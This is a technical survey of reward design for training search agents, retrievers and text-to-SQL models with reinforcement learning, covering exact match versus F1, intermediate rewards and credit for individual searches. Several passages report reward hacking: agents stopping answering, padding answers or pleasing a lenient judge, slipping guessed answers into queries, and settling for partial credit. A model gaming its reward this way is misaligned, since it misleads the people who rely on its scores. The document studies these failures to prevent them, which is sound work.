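Of the methods compared, only IGPO uses an intermediate reward. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO still start from the answer score and change how they assign credit for it, so the comparison is mostly about credit assignment.

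| Model and search-call format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.49** | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.20** | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.40 | **45.44** | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | **41.26** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | **45.52** | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

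These are average exact-match percentages over five question sets. The simplest method scored highest in three of the five settings. In the other two, an instruction-tuned model had to call the search engine in the Search-R1 format instead of Hermes, the format both models had learned in earlier training. Finer credit may help when a model has trouble with an unfamiliar format, though two cases are too few to establish that. The format mattered more than the method, and Qwen3-8B trained by the Search-R1 method scored seven points higher with the Hermes format than with the Search-R1 format.

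IGPO shows that an intermediate reward can be noisier than the answer score. It nearly matched the plain method on Qwen3-8B with Hermes but fell almost 16 points behind on the base model, which ended up searching only once per question. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the base model's weaker grasp of instructions and context, which makes its probabilities a poor measure of whether a search was useful.

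Agents that answered better didn't always search better. On 2,000 further questions with marked supporting documents, the Search-R1 agent built on Qwen3-8B answered 64.0% correctly, but its recall of those documents was 37.2%, below the 41.7% of its untrained counterpart. GiGPO raised recall from 40.0% to 49.6% but answered about the same share correctly, 63.5%. *QAgent* reports a related result from a test in which its agent answered from one fixed document, with no searching to do. The version trained on its own answers did best, and the second stage of training made the agent worse at this task.

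Better reading is useful if the trained model will write the system's answers, but much less so if another model will do the reading. Jiang and colleagues gave Claude 3 Haiku the documents that two Search-R1 agents had retrieved. With documents from the 7-billion-parameter agent, Haiku's accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 51.1% for plain retrieval and 58.9% for *s3*, so that agent had clearly learned to search. With documents from the 3-billion-parameter agent, accuracy was only 46.1%, which is worse than plain retrieval.

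### Exact match or F1?

Designers of search agents disagree about which answer score to use. Search-R1 uses exact match. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *ZeroSearch* use F1 instead for similar agents. *ZeroSearch* reports that exact match encouraged the model to write overlong answers to increase the chance of including the right one.

The complaint in *ZeroSearch* can't be true of strict exact match, which scores the answer "Cincinnati, Cleveland or Columbus" 0 if the reference is "Cincinnati". Listing several candidates raises the score only under a containment match, which accepts any answer that includes the reference. Papers don't always distinguish the two. *QAgent*, for instance, reports containment as "non-strict EM". The complaint is still a good reason not to train an answer-writing model on containment.

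Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, tested strict exact match against F1 by training the Search-R1 agent with PPO on each. They also tried a version of F1 with penalties, described below. The averages over seven question sets were:

| Model and test measure | Trained on F1 | Trained on exact match | Trained on F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, exact match | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
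| 7B, F1 | 0.471 | 0.496 | 0.525 |
| 3B, exact match | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.321 |
| 3B, F1 | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.400 |

The agents trained on exact match did better than those trained on plain F1, even when F1 was the test measure. The difference was clear for the larger model, but for the smaller one it was only 0.009 on exact match and 0.002 on F1. The even weaker agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* did better early in training with F1 as the reward. F1's partial credit may matter less once a model often gets the answer exactly right, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

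### The agent that stopped answering

The larger agent trained on F1 did badly because its training collapsed. Xu and colleagues found that during the failing stretches of the run, the agent stopped answering many questions, while its accuracy on those it did answer stayed about the same. They call this answer avoidance and attribute it to the reward, which is 0 for both a missing answer and a wrong one and so gives the model no reason to attempt a hard question.

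To repair this, they subtracted small penalties:

reward = F1 − 0.1 if the agent never searched − 0.1 if it gave no answer

The agent still earns 0 for a wrong answer after a search, but it now earns −0.1 if it searches and then gives no answer. Training became stable, and the agent overtook the one trained on exact match.

Their explanation seems incomplete, because exact match also gives 0 for both silence and a wrong answer. If anything, F1 gives the agent more reason to answer, since a partly right answer gets some reward. Silence never gets a higher reward than an attempt under either score, so giving 0 to both silence and wrong answers explains why nothing stopped the drift towards silence once it had begun, but not why it began under F1.

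Training on exact match can also collapse. This happened when Xu and colleagues used a prompt that told the agent to reason inside special tags before each action, and the number of reasoning tags surged. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. The agent had apparently received credit for the tags because they happened to accompany correct answers. A simpler prompt that did not require explicit reasoning prevented the collapse and raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's average score from 0.403 to 0.422.

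The repaired F1 reward does not prove that F1 is the better score, because Xu and colleagues added the penalties only to F1. Exact match with the same penalties might have done as well or better. On the exact-match test, the repaired agent's lead at 7 billion parameters is only 0.007. The results are stronger evidence that a fault in an answer-writing model's behaviour can be easy to fix when a program can detect it. Here, simple checks can detect whether the agent searched and whether it answered.

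### Does control over the wording explain the difference?

If an answer-writing model's control over its own wording explains why exact match suits Search-R1 and failed in *s3*, training an answer writer should greatly increase the share of its correct answers that match the reference exactly. Training a searcher should hardly affect that share. The results that Jiang and colleagues report for six question sets make it possible to check:

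| Answer writer and source of documents | Exact match | Lenient accuracy | Share of correct answers that match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B, its own searches | 43.6% | 52.7% | 83% |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1-7B's searches | 17.3% | 54.0% | 32% |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-7B, *s3* searches | 17.7% | 56.1% | 32% |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-7B, plain retrieval | 13.9% | 48.5% | 29% |

Both predictions hold. When working from Search-R1's searches, Search-R1 and the frozen model were right about equally often, but Search-R1 put its answers in the expected form far more often. Better searching raised the frozen model's accuracy by up to 7.6 points and barely changed how it worded its answers. With a frozen model like this one writing the answers, exact match would reject about two-thirds of the correct answers that a searcher made possible.

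The drawback of learning the wording from the reward is that an answer-writing model adapts to the style the scoring rule favors as well as to correctness. Even before the collapse, Xu and colleagues' agent wrote longer answers under F1 than under exact match, averaging 2.85 tokens against 2.42. Yan and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained their answer writer with PPO on two different rewards. With exact match as the reward, its F1 was 41.1 and a judge model accepted 57.5% of its answers. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the judge accepted 63.6%, but F1 fell to 33.7. Asked whether John and James had studied together, the first model replied "Yes", while the second wrote a full sentence explaining how it knew. Some of the gain in the judge's acceptance rate may come from such explanations, since the judge was instructed to be generous.

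A frozen answer writer can't learn to raise its score by padding its answers or flattering a judge. Lenient scoring is therefore safer for training an upstream component than for training a model that writes answers, provided the component can't copy a long list of possible answers into the material it passes on. This may also explain why *QAgent* could switch from strict exact match to containment when a frozen model took over answer writing from the agent.

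Control over the wording isn't strictly necessary, though, since the memory manager learned from exact match without any influence over how the answer writer phrased its replies. Wording harms an upstream component when it changes from one attempt to the next for reasons unrelated to the component's work. A frozen writer that always replies in a few words causes less of this noise, and on a multiple-choice test it causes none.

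## What makes an intermediate reward a good substitute for the end task?

An intermediate reward keeps the answer writer's wording out of the score, but it also leaves out the final answer, which is what the user cares about. Training raises whatever the reward measures, whether or not the answers improve along with it. A good intermediate reward passes five tests:

- Differences in the reward come from the component's own work.
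- The outputs that the current model writes for one prompt earn different rewards.
- The reward ranks those outputs as the end task would.
- The model can't easily raise the reward without doing its job better.
- The team can afford the labels and the computation.

### Control over what is measured

A model that writes search queries has a lot of control over recall, because the score depends only on the query and what the search engine returns for it. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write queries for PubMed, a search engine for medical papers, and ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical trials. The reward was based on recall, here the share of relevant documents found among the first 3,000 results. Training raised recall from 6.6% to 65.1% for papers and from 6.1% to 63.2% for trials. The best earlier system, a 7-billion-parameter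 model that had learned by imitating good queries, reached 24.7% for papers and 32.1% for trials.

The component doesn't need to control the reward's overall level, only the differences between attempts at the same prompt. *SeedER* (Shirzad, Wenkel and colleagues, 2026) trains a small graph network, not a language model, to answer questions by picking up to 20 nodes from a knowledge graph. A fixed procedure first narrows the graph to at most 500 candidates, which in one version loses 12% to 17% of the correct answers, depending on the dataset. The reward is recall over *all* the correct answers, so the network loses credit for nodes it could never have picked. But this shrinks the reward of every attempt at a question by the same factor, so it makes the updates smaller without giving any good attempt a negative advantage.

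### Different rewards for the model's current outputs

Many standard measures of search quality ignore results below a short cutoff. For example, nDCG@3 gives credit only for relevant results in the top three, with more credit for higher places. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered such measures too sparse to train on. Their component rewrites a question that depends on an earlier conversation, such as "when was it released?", as a query that makes sense on its own. It then looks at the top five results and can try again, for up to five steps.

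Most rewrites left the needed passage below the cutoff, so Coelho and colleagues based the reward on the passage's rank among the top 100 results. The reward falls from 2 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 10, and then more gently to 0 at rank 100. The difference is easy to see in a made-up group of four rewrites:

| Rank of the needed passage | nDCG@3 | Rank reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.73 |
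| 60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 |

Under nDCG@3 the group is tied and produces no update. Under the rank reward, training favours the rewrite that came closest.

Coelho and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate a larger one. Training on the rank reward raised its nDCG@3 from 17.5 to 40.6 on TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that often change topic. Their main results don't include a model trained on nDCG itself, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from using the denser reward.

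Imitation may already have made the reward much less sparse. It raised the share of needed passages found in the top ten from 18.4% to 34.7%. If every attempt succeeded at these rates, the share of groups of eight attempts with no success would have fallen from about 20% to 3%. The real shares must be higher because attempts at hard questions fail repeatedly, and counting only the top three passages would raise them further.

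The rank reward also gives credit for progress that a reader wouldn't notice. Moving the passage from rank 90 to rank 20 earns 0.79, nearly as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1, but someone who reads only the top five results still won't see the passage. If all the ranks in a group lie between 60 and 90, GRPO still turns the differences between them into full-size updates. Making a reward denser can therefore weaken its connection to the end task.

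### Evidence that only looks relevant

In *MemRetriever*, Jiang, Li and Li (2026) describe a reward that ranked outputs wrongly. Their 4-billion-parameter component searches a store of memories from past conversations, filters the results, and passes what remains to an answer writer. At first they rewarded the filtering step for keeping evidence similar to the reference evidence, measured by token F1 and closeness in meaning. This reward kept rising during training, but the final answers didn't improve. The component was collecting snippets that resembled the evidence but lacked the key facts.

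In a made-up example, a user asks for the name of a restaurant, and the reference evidence is "We had dinner at Luigi's on Friday".

| Snippet kept | Token F1 with the reference evidence | Contains the name |
|---|---|---|
| We had dinner at the place on Friday | 0.86 | No |
| Luigi's was lovely | 0.20 | Yes |

The useless snippet shares every word with the reference except the one that matters. Jiang, Li and Li replaced similarity with coverage, which counts how many of the needed facts the kept evidence supports. They report that this greatly reduced the build-up of irrelevant memories but give no figures for the comparison.

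### Recall, precision and F1 over passages

F1 can also measure a set of retrieved passages instead of the words in a text. Recall is then passage recall, and precision is the share of returned passages that are needed. This F1 is an intermediate reward that doesn't depend on how an answer writer phrases the answer, but it can still be a poor choice.

In *T-Search*, Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent that looks for evidence over several rounds and returns a ranked list of chunks (short pieces of documents). Another model writes the answer. In early experiments with precision and F1 as rewards, the agent learned to search less, return few chunks and finish with incomplete evidence.

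A small example suggests why. Suppose a question needs four chunks from a collection of 1,000:

| What the agent returns | Needed chunks found | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chunk after a short search | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 8 chunks after a longer search | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 chunks after a good long search | 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| The whole collection | 4 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

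Searching longer lowers F1 from 0.40 to 0.33 unless the agent searches well. Early in training the agent doesn't search well, so F1 favours stopping after finding one chunk that is likely to be relevant, and an agent that stops early gets little practice at longer searches. Recall rewards finding another relevant chunk, which the answer writer may need.

An agent can maximize recall by returning the whole collection, which is useless to an answer writer. A cap on output size prevents this. T-Search returns at most ten chunks, so once the list is full, each irrelevant chunk takes the place of one that might be needed.

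With the cap in place, Tsymboi and colleagues used recall alone as the reward. Over about 70 training steps, the average reward for English questions rose from 0.44 to 0.53, the average for Russian ones went from 0.27 to 0.40, and the agent searched more often. Answer accuracy on separate questions, taking the best of four attempts, rose by 18 percentage points to 65% in English and by 14 points to 51% in Russian. Reward and accuracy improved together, as they should if the reward ranks outputs well. But Tsymboi and colleagues give no figures for the runs with precision and F1, so the size of recall's advantage is unclear.

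A cap doesn't discourage padding, because an agent that has found everything it needs in two chunks loses no reward by adding eight irrelevant ones. This is harmless if the answer writer handles extra text well, but in Muthyam's experiment a small answer writer did worse with five pieces of text than with three. The cap should match the amount of text the answer writer can use.

The choice between recall, precision and F1 hardly matters if every attempt must return the same number of passages. For a single question, each measure is then the number of needed passages found, multiplied by a constant. All three rank the attempts identically, and they produce the same advantages in GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation removes the constant. In AutoGraph-R1, the three measures are equal because the training retriever returned exactly as many passages as the question needed. F1 over chunks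 caused trouble in T-Search because the agent could decide how much to return.

F1 has failed as a reward for three unrelated reasons. In AutoGraph-R1, the wording of answers made it noisy. In T-Search, it rewarded stopping early, and in MemRetriever, it counted shared words as evidence. Whether F1 is a good reward depends on what it compares and on which choices the model can make.

### Cheap ways to raise a reward

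A query writer can raise a retrieval score by guessing the answer and putting it in the query. *DeepRetrieval*, which measures this, based its reward for general-knowledge questions on how high the search engine ranked a document containing the answer's text. A query for the birthplace of the director of *Jaws* could then include "Cincinnati".

Jiang, Lin and colleagues used another language model to find and remove guessed answers from the queries. The trained model had put answer information into 41.5% of its queries for TriviaQA, 22.1% for Natural Questions and 4.6% for SQuAD. Removing it greatly reduced performance on TriviaQA, but performance on Natural Questions stayed strong. A correct guess can help by leading to a page that confirms it. But much of the gain on TriviaQA came from what the model already knew, so that gain probably wouldn't carry over to a company's private documents.

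Even a reward based on needed facts can fail to discourage some mistakes. After MemRetriever's reward changed to coverage, the filtering step sometimes deleted important evidence while removing duplicates. Jiang, Li and Li added a penalty of 0.6 for each needed fact lost. If no fact is lost, the component earns 0.1 for each item it removes, up to 0.3. The penalty for losing one fact is therefore twice the largest possible bonus. They also subtract a small amount for each search, because a model rewarded only for coverage could keep searching without penalty.

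These repairs are specific to one way of gaming the reward, so someone has to notice the behaviour first, and they can't see it from a rising reward. In MemRetriever, the warning sign was that the final answers had stopped improving. A team can see this only if it scores some final answers during training, even when those scores aren't part of the reward.

### The cost of labels and computation

Computing recall takes no extra model call, because T-Search just compares the identifiers of the returned chunks with those on a reference list. Making the list takes more work. Tsymboi and colleagues used a language model to write questions from connected chunks, then tried to find flaws in each question. For example, they removed one supporting chunk at a time and dropped it from the list if a model could still answer without it. About 40,000 of 67,000 candidate questions passed all the checks.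 Reinforcement learning used only 2,000 questions per language.

Even a carefully made list may omit a chunk that states the same fact as a listed one. Returning that chunk earns no reward, although the answer writer could use it just as well. These missing labels make the reward noisy, and the noise gets worse in large collections where many documents repeat the same facts.

For questions with many correct answers, computing recall also requires knowing how many there are. Shirzad and colleagues tested a simpler reward, the number of correct nodes picked divided by 20, which is the maximum number of nodes the network may return. It requires checking only the nodes the network picks. For any one question, this reward ranks attempts exactly as recall does, but it changes how much each question counts. If a question has two correct answers, one more correct pick adds 0.5 to recall but only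 0.05 to the simpler reward.

Shirzad and colleagues trained with five random seeds on each of three datasets. Replacing complete answer counts with a reward that takes less compute changed the finished network's recall by −0.39, +0.06 and −0.58 percentage points, which is less than the variation between seeds. Complete answer counts therefore seem unnecessary for training, though the researchers still used them to choose the best version of each network.

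### Partial rewards in text-to-SQL

An intermediate reward is harder to justify when no other model affects the end-task score. In text-to-SQL, a model reads a question and a database's schema (its list of tables and columns) and writes an SQL query. The database runs the query, and execution accuracy is 1 if the result matches that of a reference query and 0 otherwise. This end-task reward involves no frozen model that could add its own wording or memory. The main argument for an intermediate reward here is that execution accuracy doesn't distinguish a nearly correct query from a hopeless one.

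Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, added several intermediate rewards to execution accuracy. One is for valid syntax. Another is for schema match, the overlap between the tables and columns in the two queries. A third is for overlap in pairs of neighbouring words, and the last comes from a language model that judges incorrect queries. The weights are meant to ensure that no incorrect query outscores a correct one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on BIRD, a standard benchmark:

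| Training | Execution accuracy | Schema match | Word-pair match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.73% | 91.57% | 56.09% |
| Imitation of reference queries | 61.53% | 90.20% | 59.54% |
| Execution reward only | 62.32% | 92.17% | 57.62% |
| Plus syntax | 62.84% | 92.17% | 58.34% |
| Plus schema match | 63.10% | 92.95% | 58.34% |
| Plus word-pair match | 63.75% | 92.85% | 62.26% |
| Plus judge | 64.01% | 92.91% | 61.18% |

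Accuracy rises slightly with each added reward. On the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, each addition produced between 4 and 10 more correct answers, and all the intermediate rewards together produced about 26 more. A single score on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, or about 18 questions, so the individual gains could easily be due to chance.

The table also shows that the intermediate measures follow the end task only loosely. Imitation raised execution accuracy by 2.8 points, while schema match fell by 1.4. Adding the word-pair reward raised word-pair match by 3.9 points but accuracy by only 0.65. Two correct queries can look quite different. To find the best-paid employee, one query might sort by salary and keep the first row, while another looks up the highest salary and finds who earns it. If every query in a group is correct, execution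 accuracy alone produces no update, but the word-pair reward is still highest for the query whose wording is closest to the reference.

In *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, by contrast, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found no significant improvement from finer-grained rewards than their own, which is 1 for a correct result, 0.1 for an incorrect query that runs and 0 for one that doesn't. They also describe "lazy" behaviour, in which the model settled for easy partial credit instead of writing correct queries, but they give no measurements of it.

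Their 32-billion-parameter model led the BIRD leaderboard with 71.8%, but this doesn't show that the simple reward is better. Changes to the training schedule, the starting model and the prompt raised their development score from 64.9% to 70.5% with the same reward, which is more than three times the gain from the intermediate rewards in *Reasoning-SQL*.

GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, so making a partial reward as small as 0.1 doesn't limit its influence in groups with no correct output. If only one query in such a group runs, it gets the same advantage as a single correct query would get in a group where all the others fail.

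The model's size and starting skill may explain some of the disagreement. An early version of *Think2SQL* (2025) compared execution accuracy as a reward with a finer measure of how well the query's results matched. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 48.5% with execution accuracy and 50.0% with the finer measure, but 48.2% with either when it had first learned from worked examples. In the later version, Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that large models did well with sparse rewards, while smaller ones needed dense rewards. This fits the earlier evidence that partial credit helps most when a model rarely succeeds.

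The finer reward in *Think2SQL* still comes from the query's results, so it is an end-task reward. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes other such rewards that give credit for the share of matching columns and cells. A team that finds execution accuracy too sparse can therefore try partial credit for the result before rewarding queries for resembling the reference.

Execution accuracy can also reward incorrect queries. Many reference queries in the BIRD and Spider training sets return nothing, so an incorrect query that also returns nothing can earn full reward. Yao and colleagues removed these examples, along with queries that took more than five seconds to run, about 1,400 examples from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider. The usual comparison also turns each result into a set, which ignores duplicates, so a query that wrongly lists a customer five times can pass. *DualSQL* (2026) proposes a stricter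 comparison. *Reward Blindness* (2026) describes another option, comparing the structure of the two queries without running them. This saves computation, but it still requires a reference query and again relies on resemblance to it.

An intermediate reward makes more sense for a separate component that picks the relevant tables and columns before another model writes the query. Its labels are easy to produce because a program can extract the needed tables and columns from the reference query, as *TRUST-SQL* (2026) does. *DualSQL* trains such a component with a reward that puts recall first, since the query writer can't easily recover a missing column but can ignore an extra one. A penalty for low precision discourages the component from returning the whole schema. F1 over the chosen tables and columns gives partial credit when the component misses something.

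## How should intermediate and end-task rewards be combined?

An intermediate reward can distinguish between failed attempts that all get 0 for the answer, while an answer score keeps training tied to what the user wants. Many teams use both. Most of the evidence on how to combine them comes from search agents that write their own answers. It suggests that both the formula and whether the intermediate reward goes to the whole attempt or only to the step that earned it matter.

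### Sums, products and conditional bonuses

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, trained a search agent on the average of exact match and recall of the needed documents:

reward = (exact match + recall) / 2

Goel and colleagues' reward gives an agent 0.5 instead of 0 when it finds all the evidence but gets the answer wrong. Even without the extra training questions they generated, their agent reached 44.1% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 29.8% for Search-R1, and 72.1% recall, compared with 56.3%. They also changed how GRPO clips its updates and encouraged more varied outputs, so the reward may explain only part of the improvement.

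An average also gives 0.5 to a right answer with no evidence behind it. Multiplying the two scores would favour attempts that do well on both, but early in training almost every attempt would earn 0. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, therefore use a sum and a product together. Their model copies passages out of a long prompt while it reasons, and its reward is:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.4 × additive part + 0.4 × multiplicative part

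additive part = (answer score + evidence score) / 2

multiplicative part = √((answer score + 0.01) × (evidence score + 0.01)) − 0.01

Suppose one attempt scores 1 for the answer and 0 for the evidence, and another scores 0.5 for each. The additive part is 0.5 for both. The multiplicative part is 0.09 for the lopsided attempt and 0.5 for the balanced one.

Other designs pay the bonus only when the answer is wrong, as Jin and colleagues did with their retrieval bonus. *Search and Refine During Think* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one if the agent extracted relevant information along the way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, used a graded version, in which recall is the share of the people, places and other entities behind the question that turned up in the agent's searches:

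reward = min(correctness + λ × recall, 1)

Correctness is 0 or 1, and λ is below 1, so no failed attempt can earn as much as a correct one. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but that would give every attempt at least 1, which contradicts its description.)

The bonus didn't improve accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. Accuracy went from 15.3% to 15.1% and then 14.5% as λ rose from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.9. With λ at 0.9, the average training reward was about 0.2 higher, but the agent answered no more training questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The step that found an entity got no clear credit of its own, and the training questions may have been easy enough for the correctness reward to teach most of what was needed. Their selection of questions supports the second reason, since they kept only those that the starting model got right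 25% to 75% of the time. Even at 25%, all eight attempts in a group would fail only about 10% of the time, so few groups consisted entirely of failures that only the bonus could tell apart.

The reverse is to give the bonus only when the answer is right. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) does this with bonuses for sending several queries at once and for keeping the answer in the agent's summary of what it found. An agent that sends extra queries but answers wrongly gets neither bonus.

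The table compares five rules on four made-up attempts. The bonus, where there is one, is 0.25 for finding all the evidence.

| Attempt | Average | Product | Bonus on failure | Bonus on success | Bonus always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all the evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Right answer, no evidence | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, all the evidence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
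| Wrong answer, no evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every attempt at a question fails, the product and the success-only bonus give them all the same reward. If every attempt succeeds, the failure-only bonus does the same, so a lucky guess gets as much reward as a well-researched answer. The average and the unconditional bonus distinguish between attempts in both cases, but of the two, only the bonus gives a right answer without evidence a higher reward than a wrong answer with evidence. *SmartSearch* (2026) also rewards good queries in both successful and failed attempts, and limits how much queries can raise or lower the total reward.

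Designers usually give these additional rewards small weights. *HiPRAG* (2025) gives correct formatting a weight of 0.2 and warns that a much larger weight could teach an agent to skip searching and write correctly formatted but wrong answers.

### Credit for the search that found the evidence

All these rules produce one number for the whole attempt. If an agent makes one excellent search and two useless ones, GRPO gives all three the same advantage. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to credit the excellent search separately.

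They trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 questions, with five attempts per question and the F1 of the agent's answer as the outcome reward. They built the questions by linking facts from Wikipedia, so they knew which passages supported each step. One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. Answering it takes a chain of three facts:

- A: the monarch was Naratheinkha.
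- B: his father was Narathu.
- C: Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty.

Evidence coverage is the share of these steps for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages. A stricter version also requires prerequisites, so C counts only once the agent has evidence for A and B. In one attempt, the agent's search found evidence for A and C but not B. Suppose its next search had found B:

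| Search | Evidence found | Coverage gained | Coverage gained, with prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both versions end at 1, but they credit different searches. Under the stricter rule, C earns credit only once B has been found. Huang and colleagues also tried answer match, the crude test Jin and colleagues used for their bonus. It is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer's text, and requires no labelled passages.

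They used each measure in two ways. One adds it to the total reward, and GRPO then computes a single advantage for the attempt:

reward = F1 + 0.25 × final coverage

The other leaves the F1 advantage alone and adds credit to the words of each search query. It compares how much new evidence a search found with what the same-numbered searches in the other attempts found, and standardises the differences:

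advantage of a query token = F1 advantage + 0.5 × standardised gain × (tokens in the search call / tokens in the query)

If the first searches in five attempts gain 2/3, 1/3, 0, 0 and 0, their standardised gains are +1.57, +0.45, −0.67, −0.67 and −0.67. Training can therefore make a poor query less likely even if the attempt ended with the right answer.

The comparison is sometimes unfair. If an agent's first search found everything, its second can get negative credit for finding nothing new. This penalty might usefully discourage needless searches, but the agent trained this way searched slightly more often than the one trained on F1 alone (2.55 times per question versus 2.45).

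Huang and colleagues tested the agents on 3,197 questions from seven question sets. Training on F1 alone gave an average F1 of 51.25. The other averages were:

| Measure | Added to the total reward | Credited to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six ways of combining F1 with an intermediate reward did better than F1 alone. For every intermediate measure, crediting the reward to the search worked better than adding it to the total reward. Crediting coverage to the search helped most on questions that need several facts, where it raised F1 from 46.26 to 51.07. On single-fact questions, it raised F1 by only 1.23 points.

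### Does the credit have to reach the right search?

Crediting individual searches also makes the updates larger, which could have helped by itself. To test this, Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among attempts at the same question, so that a query often got the credit earned by another attempt's query. The total credit stayed the same, but average F1 fell from 54.34 to 52.22 for coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer match, so larger updates don't explain the gains.

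The agent still scored 0.97 points higher with shuffled coverage credit than with F1 alone. Some of the credit was probably still correct, because a random shuffle of five items leaves one in its original place on average. Chance could also explain a difference of that size. The agent did worse with shuffled answer-match credit than with no credit.

They then tested where the coverage credit was useful. It helped more in groups without ties, although one would expect it to matter most in tied groups, where the F1 advantage is zero. Compared with using the credit everywhere, limiting it to tied groups lowered average F1 by 2.27 points and answer match by 2.19. Excluding it from tied groups lowered F1 by only 0.32 points and answer match by 1.44.

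Part of the explanation is that limiting the credit to tied groups removed most of it. In a sample of 768 groups from short training runs, 332 had tied F1 scores, and in most of those the attempts also had equal coverage, which left little credit to assign. Even so, the result shows that retrieval credit does more than break ties. When F1 scores differ, the F1 advantage is still the same for every search in an attempt, and the added credit can correct that.

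The agent trained with coverage credit became better at finding evidence but not clearly better at using it. On 1,200 separate questions with marked evidence, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, and the number with complete coverage rose from 142 to 167. At the same level of coverage, its answers were about as good as those of the agent trained on F1 alone.

The smaller differences between methods are uncertain. If individual F1 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.45, an average over 3,197 questions has a standard error of 0.8 points. Each condition also appears to rest on a single training run, and the seven question sets informed some design decisions. Huang and colleagues conclude that prerequisites help when coverage is added to the total reward, but the difference is only 0.18 points. They conclude that prerequisites hurt when credit goes to the search, where the difference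 is 1.38 points. However, the prerequisites changed the coverage score in only 310 of 7,680 training attempts. Such a rarely used rule is unlikely to lower the score by 1.38 points, so much of that gap may be variation between runs. The advantage of crediting the right search is better supported, because it appeared with every measure and in both shuffling tests.

### What this changes about earlier failures

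Jin and colleagues found that their retrieval bonus usually lowered the agent's score, and concluded that retrieval rewards are unnecessary. But they gave the bonus only when the answer was wrong, and credited it to the whole attempt. When Huang and colleagues added answer match to the total reward for both right and wrong answers, average F1 rose by 1.41 points. Crediting it to the search raised F1 by 2.26 points. The failure that Jin and colleagues saw therefore can't be inherent to retrieval bonuses, or even to answer match.

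The cause of the different results is less clear, because Huang and colleagues also used a newer model, a different outcome reward and a training set with many three- and four-step questions, and they did not test a failure-only bonus. Still, their results support Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that the bonus in *InfoAgent* failed partly because the step that found the evidence got no credit of its own.

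Crediting individual steps can take a lot of computation when no labelled evidence exists. One method estimates a step's value by having the model continue from it many times and counting the successes. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested this on reasoning problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The continuations made up 91% of the generated text. The method was ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 percentage points behind after generating the same amount of text and 7.8 points behind after the same training time. Coverage doesn't need these continuations because a program can compare retrieved passages with a list, although building the list takes work.

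### A small weight can still have a large effect

A weight of 0.25 keeps the bonus secondary to the answer score only when the answer scores in a group differ. When they are tied, GRPO's normalization cancels the weight, as it does for small partial rewards in text-to-SQL.

Suppose every attempt at a question gets the same answer score c, and attempt i finds a share I of the evidence. With a bonus weight α:

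reward = c + α × I

mean reward = c + α × (mean of I)

reward − mean reward = α × (I − mean of I)

standard deviation of the reward = α × (standard deviation of I)

GRPO divides the third line by the fourth, and α disappears:

advantage = (I − mean of I) / (standard deviation of I)

Take five attempts that all answer wrongly, one of which found all the evidence while the others found none. With α at 0.25, the rewards are 0.25, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages, with the standard deviation that Huang and colleagues used, are +1.79 for the attempt with the evidence and −0.45 for the others. A weight of 0.01 would give exactly the same advantages. (GRPO implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only for extremely small weights.)

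The weight does matter in a mixed group. Suppose one attempt answers correctly without evidence, another finds all the evidence but answers wrongly, and three do neither. The rewards are 1, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, and the attempt that found the evidence gets an advantage of 0. With a weight of 1, it would get +1.10, the same as the correct answer.

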